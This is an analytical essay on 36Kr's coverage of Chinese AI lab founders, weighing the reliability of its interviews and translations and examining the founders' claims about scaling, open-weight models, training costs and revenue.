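# 36Kr's interviews and profiles of Chinese AI lab founders: Moonshot, Baichuan, 01.AI, Zhipu and MiniMax

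## What 36Kr publishes and who the founders are

36Kr is a Chinese news company that covers technology, start-ups and their investors. It is based in Beijing, launched its website in December 2010 and has been listed on Nasdaq since November 2019. In recent years it has published interviews, profiles and reprinted material on the founders of China's AI model companies, including Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, Wang Xiaochuan of Baichuan, Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI, Tang Jie and Zhang Peng of Zhipu, and Yan Junjie of MiniMax. The founders talk at length about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work), giving their models away, making money and their American rivals.

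The founders speak publicly mostly in Chinese, and some of them rarely do so. Yang rarely gives interviews and has no public social-media account, according to Caixin Global's AI-generated summary of its profile of him. A single interview can therefore have a lot of influence abroad, so it helps to know who conducted it, who edited it, and who or what translated it.

### The company and its two desks

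Two of 36Kr's desks are relevant here, and both have several English names. Intelligent Emergence (智能涌现) reports on AI. 36Kr's annual report for 2025 translates the name as "The Emergence of Intelligence", while machine-translated pages use "Smart Emergence". Undercurrent Waves (暗涌), called just "Waves" in the annual report, covers investors and where they put their money. Many foreign readers have heard of 36Kr only because Undercurrent Waves interviewed Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, in 2023 and 2024. In a statement to investors, *Substantial Efficiency Gains from Cost Optimization, Unlocking New Growth* (2025), 36Kr calls itself the only technology outlet in the world to have interviewed him exclusively twice.

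Most of what 36Kr publishes is unlike those interviews. It reports a staff of 42 writers and an output of 165,452 items in 2025, which would be nearly 4,000 per writer. Some of these must be short news flashes. Others come from more than 2,262 media outlets, research institutions and commentators that have arrangements allowing 36Kr to select, edit and post their work. A tool called "AI Media Coverage" had also generated 993 reports by the middle of 2025.

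36Kr gets most of its money from companies of the kind it writes about. In the first half of 2025, online advertising brought in 74.5 million of its 93.2 million yuan in revenue, and advertising for AI products grew by more than half in a year. The clients it names include Alibaba, which has invested in Moonshot, and ByteDance, whose models compete with those of all five companies. 36Kr says its writers choose their topics and do their research independently, which may well be true. But it has reasons to stay on good terms with founders, so the questions in its interviews deserve as much attention as the answers.

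Chinese regulations also limit what 36Kr can publish. An automated filter checks every item against a list of keywords that 36Kr updates to follow the regulations, and editors then review the articles by hand. 36Kr occasionally brings in outside consultants who know the rules. It also warns its shareholders that it has no licence for internet news and that the authorities could penalise it for this. A founder who says nothing about government policy in a 36Kr interview may therefore still have an opinion on it.

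### Two routes into English

The more careful route runs through KrASIA, an English-language site that 36Kr's affiliate in Singapore operates. It dates from 2017 and, as KrASIA's *About Us* explains, also sells consulting. 36Kr does not control it: another company took 51% of the affiliate in 2019. KrASIA's editors translate a selection of 36Kr's articles and cut them to length. They are open about doing so. At the top of KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee on AI's next frontier* the byline reads "36Kr English", a line before the first question warns that the editors have condensed the conversation, and a note at the end names the reporter who wrote the Chinese original, Zhou Xinyu. (One of Moonshot's co-founders is also a Zhou Xinyu. They are different people, and their names look different in Chinese characters.)

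The other route is eu.36kr.com. When 36Kr (2024) announced the site, it promised European readers the same information at the same time as readers in China, in English and German as well as Chinese. Language models do the translating, and 36Kr expected them to help with first drafts too. The site offers far more material than KrASIA, and sooner, but possibly nobody has checked the English against the Chinese.

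The software tends to translate company names word by word, so 01.AI appears as "Zero-One Everything" and Moonshot as "Dark Side of the Moon". Both are accurate translations of the Chinese names, and Yang named Moonshot after his favourite Pink Floyd album. But a reader who searches the site for "Moonshot" will miss articles that use the translated name.

One page appears to call the robot maker AgiBot "Zhipu". AgiBot's Chinese name, Zhiyuan, begins with the same character as Zhipu. The mistake would attribute a robot company's claims to a language-model company. The best way to tell which company a page covers is to check the people it names. A page that names Deng Taihua and Peng Zhihui as founders is about AgiBot, even if Zhipu is in the headline. Zhipu's leading figures are Tang Jie and Zhang Peng.

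The English text of one speech includes a remark from the translation software that it did not understand a term. Nothing separates the remark from the speaker's words, so a reader could mistake it for modesty on his part. Here the problem is visible in the text, but when the software guesses, the English reads smoothly and only the Chinese page can settle what the founder said. It is worth checking the Chinese for any number, technical term or sentence to be quoted.

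### Four kinds of text

A founder's words reach 36Kr in four ways, and they are not equally good evidence of what he thinks.

The best of these pieces are interviews by 36Kr's own staff. A reporter who follows the industry picks the subjects and can return to a question the founder has dodged. The byline names the reporter and usually an editor, and the questions appear under 36Kr's name. The January 2025 interview with Lee is an example. These conversations are still edited, so an editor may have reordered the answers or cut material between them.

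The KrASIA page just described comes from Lee's appearance in November 2024 at WISE, 36Kr's annual business conference in Beijing. It is laid out as an interview, with questions under 36Kr's name and a staff reporter credited at the end. The questioner, identified only in the introduction, was Feng Dagang, 36Kr's chief executive, who spoke with Lee on stage. Feng did not press Lee hard. When Lee said that 01.AI's model cost one five-hundredth of what OpenAI's GPT-4 had cost at first, Feng called the figure "incredibly persuasive" and did not ask how the two models compared on any particular task.

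36Kr (2025) lists a manager from JD.com, one of its advertising clients, among the speakers at the following year's conference. 36Kr also used the conference to hand out honours and launch a service for companies that want to go public. A founder who speaks at such an event is addressing customers and investors, so his talk is reliable evidence of what he wants them to believe, but not necessarily of what he believes himself.

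Internal documents that 36Kr has obtained, such as Tang Jie's letter to Zhipu's staff, are useful because the founder (or someone in his office) chose the words for people who know the company well. The 36Kr reporter who signs the article attributes the document to the company, vouches that it is real and decides which passages to print. But nobody has tested the document's claims, and nobody could ask the author what he meant. Such letters aren't really private either, since the head of a well-known company can expect a letter to all his staff to reach the press and any shareholders.

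The weakest evidence comes from republished articles, which another outlet wrote and 36Kr carries under that outlet's byline. 36Kr promises to name the source of all such material, usually in a line giving the account on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, where the article first appeared. Yan Junjie's talk with Luo Yonghao, an entrepreneur who now hosts a long-form interview show, reached 36Kr's readers through a republished article. Yan did say these things to Luo, but the article's writer selected a few minutes from a long recording, and English readers see that selection through a machine translation. It therefore matters whether the original outlet interviewed the founder or only wrote up what he had told somebody else.

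### The five companies

Yang Zhilin co-founded Moonshot AI in early 2023, after a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and an earlier start-up. Moonshot launched its chatbot, Kimi, that October and gives its models the same name. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was the largest model yet that anyone could download. Moonshot is still private but will probably go public soon. In July it told investors that it might list in as little as six months, while it was finishing a private funding round that could value it at more than $30 billion, according to ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough*. In September the Chinese outlet LatePost reported that Moonshot had filed confidentially in Hong Kong, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. Ruberry (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes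 Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, described plans for a second listing in Shanghai. By October Moonshot was valued at about $50 billion and was reportedly aiming to list in the first quarter of 2027, according to Kitson (2026), in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*.

Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2019. Tang Jie, a professor there, co-founded it, and Zhang Peng is chief executive. Its main product is the GLM family of language models. It listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and the Beijing Municipal Government, in *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026), hailed it as the first listed company anywhere whose core business is general-purpose AI models. Sources use different names for the company. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan* uses the listed company's name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, and Caixin Global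 uses Z.AI. Tang taught Yang Zhilin at Tsinghua and called him the best student he had seen in years, so a founder commenting on another's company may be talking about someone he knows well.

Yan Junjie left his job as a vice president at SenseTime, a Chinese computer-vision company, to start MiniMax, which he registered in Shanghai in December 2021. MiniMax sells directly to consumers more than the other four labs do, chiefly through Talkie, an app for chatting with invented characters, and Hailuo AI, which makes videos. It listed in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026, one day after Zhipu, and Turing Post reports that its shares rose 109% on the first day.

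Wang Xiaochuan, who used to run the search engine Sogou, founded Baichuan in 2023. The company began with general-purpose language models, releasing several for anyone to download, and has since turned to medicine. It has not gone public.

Kai-Fu Lee is the founder best known outside China. He was an executive at Apple, Microsoft and Google before he became a venture capitalist. He founded 01.AI in 2023 to build the Yi models, including Yi-Lightning, the cheap model he was promoting at WISE. 01.AI is also unlisted and now earns most of its money from business customers.

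### Pre-training, open weights and the scaling law

All five companies started by training their own large language models. The first and most expensive stage is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large amount of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the next predictions slightly better. Later, cheaper stages train the model to answer questions and follow instructions. When a founder says that his company has given up pre-training, he means that it now builds on a model that someone else has pre-trained.

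A company that has trained a model can make it open-weight, which means anyone may download, run and modify its parameters. It can also keep the model closed, on its own computers, and let customers use it through an app or a paid interface. The founders usually call open-weight models "open source", which slightly overstates what the companies share, because the training data and training software often stay in-house. MiniMax, for example, released the parameters of several models but kept its training systems to itself.

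Kimi K3 is free to download, but running it costs money. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. That is far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory, so most people who use the model will pay someone to run it for them. Often they will pay Moonshot, so the company can give the model away and still sell access to it.

The scaling law is the reason models have grown to this size. It is an observed regularity: as developers add computing power, data and parameters together, the model's prediction error falls along a smooth and predictable curve. Yan saw a version of it as an intern at the search company Baidu in 2014, when speech recognition kept improving steadily with more data and more chips. In its simplest form the law is

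L = a × C^(−b)

where L is the prediction error, C is the computing power spent on training, and a and b are constants that researchers measure by experiment. The important thing about b is that it is small. OpenAI's first published estimate for language models, in 2020, was about 0.05. At that value ten times the computing power lowers the error by only 11%, and halving the error takes about a million times as much.

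The scaling law predicts steady progress at a steeply rising cost, and two people can both accept it and still disagree about whether to pay. It predicts a model's error, but customers pay for usefulness, and a small drop in error may bring an ability that earlier models lacked or nothing a customer would notice. At WISE, Lee also spoke of a second scaling law, which he credited OpenAI with revealing. It applies at the inference stage, when a finished model is answering questions. The extra computing power lets the model work longer on each answer, so the cost comes with every question rather than once at the start.

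## Late 2024 and 2025: Kai-Fu Lee and Zhang Peng on the cost of larger models

By late November 2024, many people in the AI industry suspected that making models bigger no longer brought worthwhile gains. At its WISE conference in Beijing on 28 and 29 November, 36Kr asked the heads of two Chinese labs about this. Feng Dagang told Kai-Fu Lee that the scaling law seemed to have reached its limit and asked what the new consensus was. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, answered a similar question. Neither thought progress was over, but Lee concluded that start-ups should stop trying to build the largest models, while Zhang concluded that large models still had plenty to learn.

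### Lee's case for cheap models

Lee accepted the scaling law but objected to the cost of training larger models. In KrASIA's translation, he put the cost of training GPT-4 at $100 million and guessed that GPT-5 might cost $1 billion, GPT-6 $10 billion and GPT-7 $100 billion. He thought OpenAI might keep paying such sums, but that they did not suit China's technology giants, let alone its start-ups.

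The last three figures were guesses about models that did not exist yet. Still, they make the argument easy to follow. From GPT-4 to GPT-7 the bill grows a thousandfold. If all of that money bought computing power at a constant price, then OpenAI's 2020 estimate of the exponent, 0.05, would give

1000^(−0.05) ≈ 0.71

or a prediction error only 29% lower. That might be a bargain or a waste, and Lee's point was that a start-up could not afford to find out.

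On 7 December, at the T-EDGE conference run by the Chinese business outlet TMTPost, Lee gave two reasons for the poor returns. The transcript is in *AGI Likely to Occur in Seven Years, Says 01.Ai Founder Lee* (Sun, 2024). First, the supply of text grows slowly, and Lee considered text a more concentrated source of intelligence than video or machine-generated data. Second, the more chips a lab links together, the more time they spend passing data to one another instead of calculating. He said that two chips produce 1.95 times the output of one, but that going from 100,000 chips to 200,000 adds little. He must have been exaggerating, since labs would then have little reason to buy the second 100,000.

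His argument about speed is better. Larger models answer more slowly, and so do reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. If reasoning makes a model 20 times slower, one that used to answer in 3 seconds needs a minute, which is too long for many purposes, but one that used to answer in 0.3 seconds needs only 6 seconds. So a lab with a very fast basic model can add reasoning and still answer soon enough that people will wait.

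01.AI tried to get this speed by storing results in memory and reusing them, so that its expensive chips had less to calculate. It also designed each model around the machines that would run it. Both methods require model builders to work closely with the people who build the computing systems. At WISE, Lee used this point to defend what he called the "three-in-one" strategy of keeping models, infrastructure and applications in one company. He compared it to the way Apple made the iPhone.

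The result was Yi-Lightning. Lee said that GPT-4 had cost $75 per million tokens just over a year earlier and that Yi-Lightning cost 0.99 yuan, or about $0.14:

75 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 536

So his "500 times" is a fair rounding, if one accepts the $75. When GPT-4 came out, OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for the standard version, and twice as much for a version that could handle longer documents. At T-EDGE, Lee quoted a price that assumed three input tokens for every output token. At that ratio, the standard version cost $37.50 per million tokens and the long-document version cost $75. Lee seems to have used the more expensive one. Compared with the standard version, the saving is still large, at about 270 times.

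These are also prices, which a company can set below cost to win customers. A low price matters little unless the model is good. Lee said that Yi-Lightning beat both the original GPT-4 and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. He was probably relying on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people choose between two anonymous answers. The ranking is decent evidence that people liked Yi-Lightning's answers, but weaker evidence that the model could do difficult work.

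### Zhang's levels

Zhang agreed that progress in language was running out, telling WISE that models were nearing the limit of what human data can teach them about it. He said there was still room to improve vision, reasoning, tool use and self-learning. He arranged AI's abilities in levels, with language at the bottom and reasoning, tool use and self-learning above it. OpenAI had shown its staff a similar scale that July, from chatbots through "reasoners" and agents to AI that could do the work of a whole organisation.

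Zhang estimated that reasoning stood at about 60% of human level, so he saw a lot of room for improvement. The figure is hard to interpret because there is no agreed unit of reasoning, and a model may beat most people at competition mathematics but fail at a puzzle that a child could solve.

He also called the fear of AI ruling humanity premature. That would follow if the upper levels were a long way off, but ranking abilities doesn't show how soon AI will reach them. Self-learning is a problem for his argument, since a system that could teach itself might get through the remaining levels much faster than people got it through the earlier ones.

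Lee and Zhang disagreed less about the technology than one might expect. Lee told T-EDGE that larger models and longer reasoning together offered a path to AGI, but he didn't want 01.AI to pay for the larger models. Each man's position suited his business, since Lee had a cheap model to sell and Zhang's lab needed investors to keep paying for training. Zhipu has continued to train its own models, including GLM-5.2.

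### The Alibaba arrangement

On 7 January 2025, less than six weeks after WISE, Intelligent Emergence published its interview with Lee. 01.AI was giving up on training the largest models itself. Alibaba had made offers to the company's pre-training and infrastructure teams, and the two companies were forming a joint laboratory. Under the plan, 01.AI could use the outputs of a very large "teacher model" to train smaller and cheaper ones, a technique called distillation. Lee denied that 01.AI had sold its chips. He said only large companies could afford the largest models.

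He also disclosed that 01.AI had revenue of more than 100 million yuan, about 70% of it from businesses. At the exchange rate he had used for Yi-Lightning, 100 million yuan is about $14 million, one-seventh of what he thought GPT-4 had cost to train and about one-seventieth of his guess for GPT-5. But start-ups normally pay for training with investors' money, so 01.AI's training budget depended more on how much Lee could raise, and how much he wanted to raise, than on revenue.

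This is hard to reconcile with what he had told Feng at WISE, that splitting up models, infrastructure and applications would make the results less efficient. Now another company was making offers to the people responsible for two of the three. Feng had congratulated him on how consistent 01.AI's strategy had been.

Lee said he had been planning the change for months. If so, he was already planning it while he defended the old arrangement on stage. His remark at WISE that several companies had moved from pre-training to other things and were "doing okay" looks different in hindsight.

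A kinder reading is that Lee had defended integration as a way to make fast, cheap models, and 01.AI could go on designing those while somebody else trained the teacher model. But a customer or job applicant who heard him in November would surely have assumed that the pre-training team was staying. The change came out only in an interview about the teams and the chips, not in a friendly conversation at a business conference.

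### Lee's forecasts and 01.AI's new business

Lee's forecast for AGI appears in English in two versions. Sun's headline and summary say seven years from December 2024, or late 2031. In the transcript below them, Lee cites an estimate of around 2030 from the research group Epoch AI and calls it "quite reliable". He also said that AI would one day be able to do more things than people can, but perhaps not everything that people can do.

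As Lee described it, the estimate he endorsed assumes that reaching AGI would take another improvement as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and that GPT-6 or GPT-7 would have to deliver it. By the figures he had given at WISE about nine days earlier, those models would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion to train. So Lee expected somebody to spend that much, but he told researchers at 01.AI to avoid overambitious AGI experiments.

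In an interview with Bloomberg on 20 March 2025, Lee guessed that only DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps a fourth company would keep training very large models in China. He said investors in both countries no longer wanted to fund companies that trained them. 01.AI (零一万物) posted the conversation in both languages under the title *彭博社对话李开复* ("Bloomberg talks to Kai-Fu Lee").

The English version on the page is bleaker than the Chinese one. In English, Lee says that in most markets the winner makes a lot of money, the runner-up breaks even and everyone else "dies". In 01.AI's Chinese text, most of the others fall short of success, and he mentions a possible fourth or fifth company, compared with only a possible fourth in the English.

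So far Lee's forecast has been too narrow. Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax have all kept training their own models, and investors have funded all three generously, two of them through the stock market. Lee allowed for a fourth company, but he was wrong to expect investors to lose interest, and his view of the whole market depended on that assumption.

Lee also changed his mind about open models, or at least his emphasis. In December he told T-EDGE that the best closed models outperformed open ones and that with free models "you get what you pay for", but in March he told Bloomberg that open source would win. DeepSeek had become prominent between the two statements. Lee said that almost everybody in China was talking about it during the Chinese New Year holiday, and that chief executives came back to work wanting it in their companies.

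Lee's offer to businesses had changed much less. In December he promised that a business would get better results by paying 01.AI than by adapting an open model on its own, even if the model was 01.AI's. By March 01.AI had a platform that connected DeepSeek's model to a company's databases and let staff build applications on it. Lee compared DeepSeek to the core of Windows, which is of little use to most people without the rest of the system. 01.AI would supply the other software a business needed to use DeepSeek.

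In June 2026 he explained the retreat more plainly in an interview with Huxiu, a Chinese business site, titled *对话李开复* ("A conversation with Kai-Fu Lee") (宋, 2026). He said foundation models were a war of resources that was bound to leave only a few companies standing. He had treated the decision as a business question, asking himself how much 01.AI would need to raise to come first and how likely it was to succeed. He now modelled 01.AI on Palantir, the American company that sells data and decision software to governments and large organisations. 01.AI had also formed a joint venture with the Thai conglomerate CP Group that uses AI on chicken farms.

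Huxiu put 01.AI's orders at about 500 million yuan for 2025 and its contracts at 1.5 billion yuan for 2026 so far. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 100 million yuan of revenue from the January 2025 interview, because customers pay for orders over time and sometimes cancel them. But they suggest that businesses want what Lee is now selling.

By July the company was adapting open-weight models and selling them to businesses together with data software. Half of its business was outside China, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*. She writes that Lee gave up the model race "after DeepSeek", which is only partly right. DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made it famous, on 20 January 2025. The 36Kr interview had appeared two weeks before, so Lee had already decided to leave the largest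 models to others. DeepSeek then gave him a free model good enough to build on.

In the autumn, state-backed investors in Hangzhou put hundreds of millions of yuan into 01.AI, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026). *新华访谈丨对话李开复* (2026), an interview by 新华网, the website of the state news agency Xinhua, reported in November that the company has placed its headquarters in the city. By then Lee was explaining Chinese AI companies to Americans much as he had at WISE. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'Chinese companies are born to make money'*, reported his view that the US misunderstands what drives them.

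### Whether scaling had stalled

Two years after WISE, OpenAI released data that bear directly on Feng's question. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's record of pre-training loss, the prediction error that the scaling law describes. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses that record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

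The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested each one on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. Cotra and Denain found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Because the scale is logarithmic, the first rate means that, on a typical token, a model gave the correct token about 2% more probability than a model from the year before, and the second rate means about 17% more.

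So pre-training could still improve models, though Feng had reason to think otherwise. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that pre-training differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was a larger model.

The pause may have had more to do with OpenAI than with scaling. In the forum post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pre-training for two years and then, in early 2026, got the benefit of two years' research all at once. That would explain both the slow stretch and the sudden drop, and it fits GPT-4.5's better score. gw is guessing from outside the company, but the explanation is plausible.

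The measurements also have weaknesses. The sample of code is small, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort comparisons between older and newer models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) provides some support from a second lab, with a curve for Anthropic in which loss also falls over time.

Zhang had said that reasoning could improve even as language ability approached its limit, and it did. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had about the same pre-training loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found faster progress around the arrival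 of reasoning models on most of its measures. On the one measure that showed no change, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools.

He was less right about the bottom level, because models have kept getting better at predicting text, or at least code, since he spoke. Pachocki also argues that the other techniques mostly make use of intelligence that comes from pre-training. If so, progress on Zhang's upper levels still depends on the bottom one.

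Lee said that scaling cost too much for a start-up, not that it had stopped working. METR's chart plots progress against dates rather than money or computing power, so it settles less about his claim than it seems to. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against the computing power used in training, which would be more useful for judging Lee's claim. The recent gains may have come from OpenAI using vastly more computing power, as Lee would have expected, or from better methods that cost little. All 13 models also come from one of the richest AI companies in the world, so their progress is little evidence of what a company with 01.AI's budget could have done.

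Kimi K3 is better evidence against him, because Moonshot, a start-up founded in the same year as 01.AI, trained a very large model. But Moonshot could raise billions of dollars to do it, and few start-ups can.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov roughly estimates how much progress companies can still make if they leave pre-training to others. He compared open-weight reasoning models whose underlying pre-trained models were equally good at predicting text. Their scores on a general index of capability still rose over time, at about 52% of the pace of the best open-weight models (the plausible range is 35% to 75%). Later training alone might therefore give a company about half of the progress. 01.AI can hope for the other half too, but only while companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep giving better models away.

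## 2025 and 2026: Yan Junjie and Yang Zhilin on open models and US labs

Yang Zhilin of Moonshot and Yan Junjie of MiniMax kept training their own models, although Kai-Fu Lee thought only large companies could afford the largest ones, and they let anyone download many of them. 36Kr has carried much of what the two men say about this, but most of it came from questions other people asked. Reddit users asked the questions in Moonshot's session of November 2025, and Luo Yonghao interviewed Yan for his own show. A search for interviews with either man by 36Kr's staff found none, though some may exist. Yang's fullest account of his early views and Yan's most recent statements come from outside 36Kr altogether.

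### Yang's early case against open models

In early 2024 Yang thought giving away a leading model made little sense. He explained why in two interviews, one with Overseas Unicorn, a Chinese publication on technology companies, and a longer one with Zhang Xiaojun of Tencent News, who published it on 29 February. Moonshot was then a year old, had 80 employees and was raising its third funding round.

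Zhang asked whether a company could build on open models. Yang answered that open models were behind closed ones and seemed unlikely to catch up. He said that anyone can improve ordinary open-source software and quickly see whether the change works, but testing a change to a large model takes a lot of expensive chips, so many outside contributions go untested, and that closed labs attract the researchers and the money. He thought it would probably be unreasonable for a company with the leading model to release it, but a company that had fallen behind might do so because its model was "already worthless".

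He gave Overseas Unicorn another reason, which was user data. Midjourney, a closed image generator, can learn from what its users do. Many people use Stable Diffusion, an open rival, through copies run by others, so its makers can only improve the underlying model. This mattered to Yang because he expected human-written data to run short and developers to eventually learn more from their users. He saw AGI and a popular product as goals in themselves, and thought a company that cared too little about its users might never reach AGI. Moonshot therefore made a consumer app and stayed out of the business market.

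Yang told Zhang that "some degree of AGI" would arrive within three years, or by early 2027. The two milestones he named were a single design that handles every medium and AI that keeps improving without new human data. He told Overseas Unicorn that true AGI would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and that the business would have to start paying for some of that itself.

### How Moonshot came to give its models away

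Moonshot released the parameters of Kimi K2 in July 2025 and those of K2 Thinking, a version that reasons step by step, in November. Willison (2025) writes in *Kimi K2 Thinking* that the model has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them on each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, lets a model store a lot of knowledge while limiting the computation needed for each token.

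Within days, Yang and his colleagues answered questions on Reddit, and 36Kr reported the session. They said Moonshot would keep releasing its models. They also disputed a widely repeated claim that K2 Thinking cost $4.6 million to train, which *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques* traces to CNBC. They said the number was not official and that much of the real cost was in research and experiments, which are hard to price.

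A rough calculation shows what the number might cover. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, and Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

An Nvidia H800, a chip made for the Chinese market, might perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. At that speed, the run would take about 2 million chip-hours and cost about $4 million at $2 per chip-hour. So $4.6 million is plausible as the cost of renting the chips for one successful run. It would not cover salaries, failed runs or the experiments Moonshot used to decide which run to attempt.

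The United Nations University, in an article on its website, took K2 Thinking as proof that better algorithms can replace "brute-force capital". The cost of renting chips for one training run can't prove that, and Moonshot has since raised billions of dollars.

K2 Thinking's licence, which Willison calls "not quite open source", is also some evidence of Moonshot's motives. Nearly everyone, including start-ups, may build on the model without paying or crediting Moonshot. But commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users must display the name Kimi K2, so a very large company that uses the model has to advertise a competitor.

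Moonshot's team also hinted that it might keep a more dangerous model closed. Tang Jie of Zhipu uses safety as an argument for openness, so the two companies could reach opposite decisions about the same model. It would be hard to hold Moonshot to its hint, since the company itself would decide what counts as dangerous.

Kimi K3, nearly three times the size of K2, followed on 16 July 2026, and Moonshot promised to make it available for download on 27 July. O'Brien (2026), in *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own*, reported that K3 came first in a ranking of how well models program the visible part of websites. Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, runs the ranking. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said that open Chinese models were starting to surpass closed American ones.

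Others thought K3 was good but still behind. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* put the gap at three to five months, down from a disputed six to nine. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi said it was at least four months and guessed six. He thought K3's later training was closer to the frontier than its pre-training, and that K3 probably did better on benchmarks than it would in practice.

Some users complained about the price of K3, which cost more to use than any earlier Chinese model. Analysts at Bank of America found that it was still half as expensive as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but that comparison may overstate the savings. Moonshot published K3's benchmark scores at maximum effort, which according to thezvi typically takes many more tokens than American models use in similar tests. If K3 needs twice as many tokens as Sol to finish a job, the customer saves no money.

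Yang has reversed Moonshot's practice, but he may not have abandoned his old reasoning. He said in 2024 that companies that were behind might release their models, and by thezvi's and Interconnects' estimates, Moonshot is still behind. But he underestimated the value of a second-place model. Customers pay to use K3 even though they could download it, and investors value Moonshot at about $50 billion. A better test of his views would be whether Moonshot still gave its best model away if it took a clear lead.

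### Yan on coming second

Yan made a similar argument openly. In an article that 36Kr republished from another outlet in December 2025, he told Luo that a company in second place has to be open, as Android was. Google let any manufacturer use Android, while Apple kept the iPhone's software to itself, and Android ended up on most of the world's phones.

The comparison is useful but leaves out that Google made money from the advertising and app sales that Android phones brought in. MiniMax makes money mainly by selling access to its models, which anyone else with enough chips can also do. Android also kept its position because developers had written so many apps for it, whereas a programmer can often switch from one language model to another by changing a few lines of code.

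Yan's answer is to run the models more cheaply than anyone else. 杨 (2026), in *MiniMax创始人闫俊杰：将一直开源直到实现AGI* ("MiniMax founder Yan Junjie: we will stay open source until AGI"), reported his view that MiniMax will become profitable by lowering the cost of inference rather than raising prices. Cheaper inference also helps with training, because every attempt a model makes at a task in reinforcement learning requires inference. If each attempt costs half as much, the same budget buys twice as many.

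There is some evidence that open models attract free help from outside developers. They built about 300 models on MiniMax's H3 within two weeks of its release, according to 钛媒体's *下跌周期中的MinMax* ("MiniMax in a falling market"). The American company fal.ai trained one of them further to make a five-second video in under three seconds. That is a good counterexample to Yang's claim that outsiders lack the computing power to contribute much. But fal.ai's customers may well pay fal.ai rather than MiniMax, and the derivative models don't necessarily bring MiniMax revenue.

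In the conversation with Luo, Yan also defined AGI by its ability to take in and produce several media, which helps explain why a company of MiniMax's size works on both text and video. This definition is close to Yang's first milestone, but it is weak by itself because a system could handle text, sound and video and still be bad at most jobs. Yan also admitted that creators feel some fear of strong models, even though his company sells them.

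He called the number of daily users a "vanity metric" and said that the model is the product. That view was surprising from the company behind Talkie, but MiniMax's sales have since become more consistent with it. By August 2026, annual recurring revenue had passed $800 million, with more than 80% coming from businesses. MiniMax's revenue for all of 2025 was $79 million, with 73% from outside China, according to Henan Daily (2026), in *了不起的豫商* ("Remarkable entrepreneurs from Henan"). The two revenue figures aren't fully comparable, since recurring revenue projects current sales over a year and customers may leave, but MiniMax has clearly grown very fast.

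36Kr's own 2025 feature on MiniMax doesn't quote Yan at all. KrASIA published an edited English version of the article, by the 36Kr writer Xiao Xi, as *MiniMax finds its "aha moment"*. It begins with AI-generated cats diving from a high platform, praises the company's models at length, and ends by describing MiniMax as a company that never seems to tire. It does include a fair amount about the technology, and reports that MiniMax trained its M1 model by reinforcement learning on 512 H800 chips in three weeks for about $530,000. That is roughly $2 per chip-hour, so this figure too looks like the cost of renting chips for a single run.

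The feature also repeats a *Financial Times* estimate that MiniMax had revenue of around $70 million in 2024. Henan Daily reports that revenue grew by 158.9% to reach $79 million in 2025, which implies

79 ÷ 2.589 ≈ $30.5 million

for 2024, less than half the estimate. Xiao could not have known this in the middle of 2025, when MiniMax was still private, but someone who interviewed Yan could at least have asked him.

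### What the 5% measures

Yan told Luo that the leading US labs had 100 times MiniMax's valuation and revenue and spent 50 to 100 times as much, yet were perhaps 5% ahead in technology. The revenue comparison holds up reasonably well, since 100 times MiniMax's 2025 revenue is $7.9 billion and OpenAI took in about $13 billion that year. The valuation ratio changed enormously within months, without a similar change in technology, as MiniMax's shares fell from a peak of HK$1,330 in March 2026 to HK$156 by November.

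The 5% is much harder to determine. Yan used it again that month when Lawrence Burns of the British investment trust Scottish Mortgage visited him, saying that the best Chinese models reached about 95% of the performance of the best American ones at a tenth of the cost. A tenth is much more than a fiftieth or a hundredth, though he may have been comparing the cost of the models in one conversation and the companies' total spending in the other.

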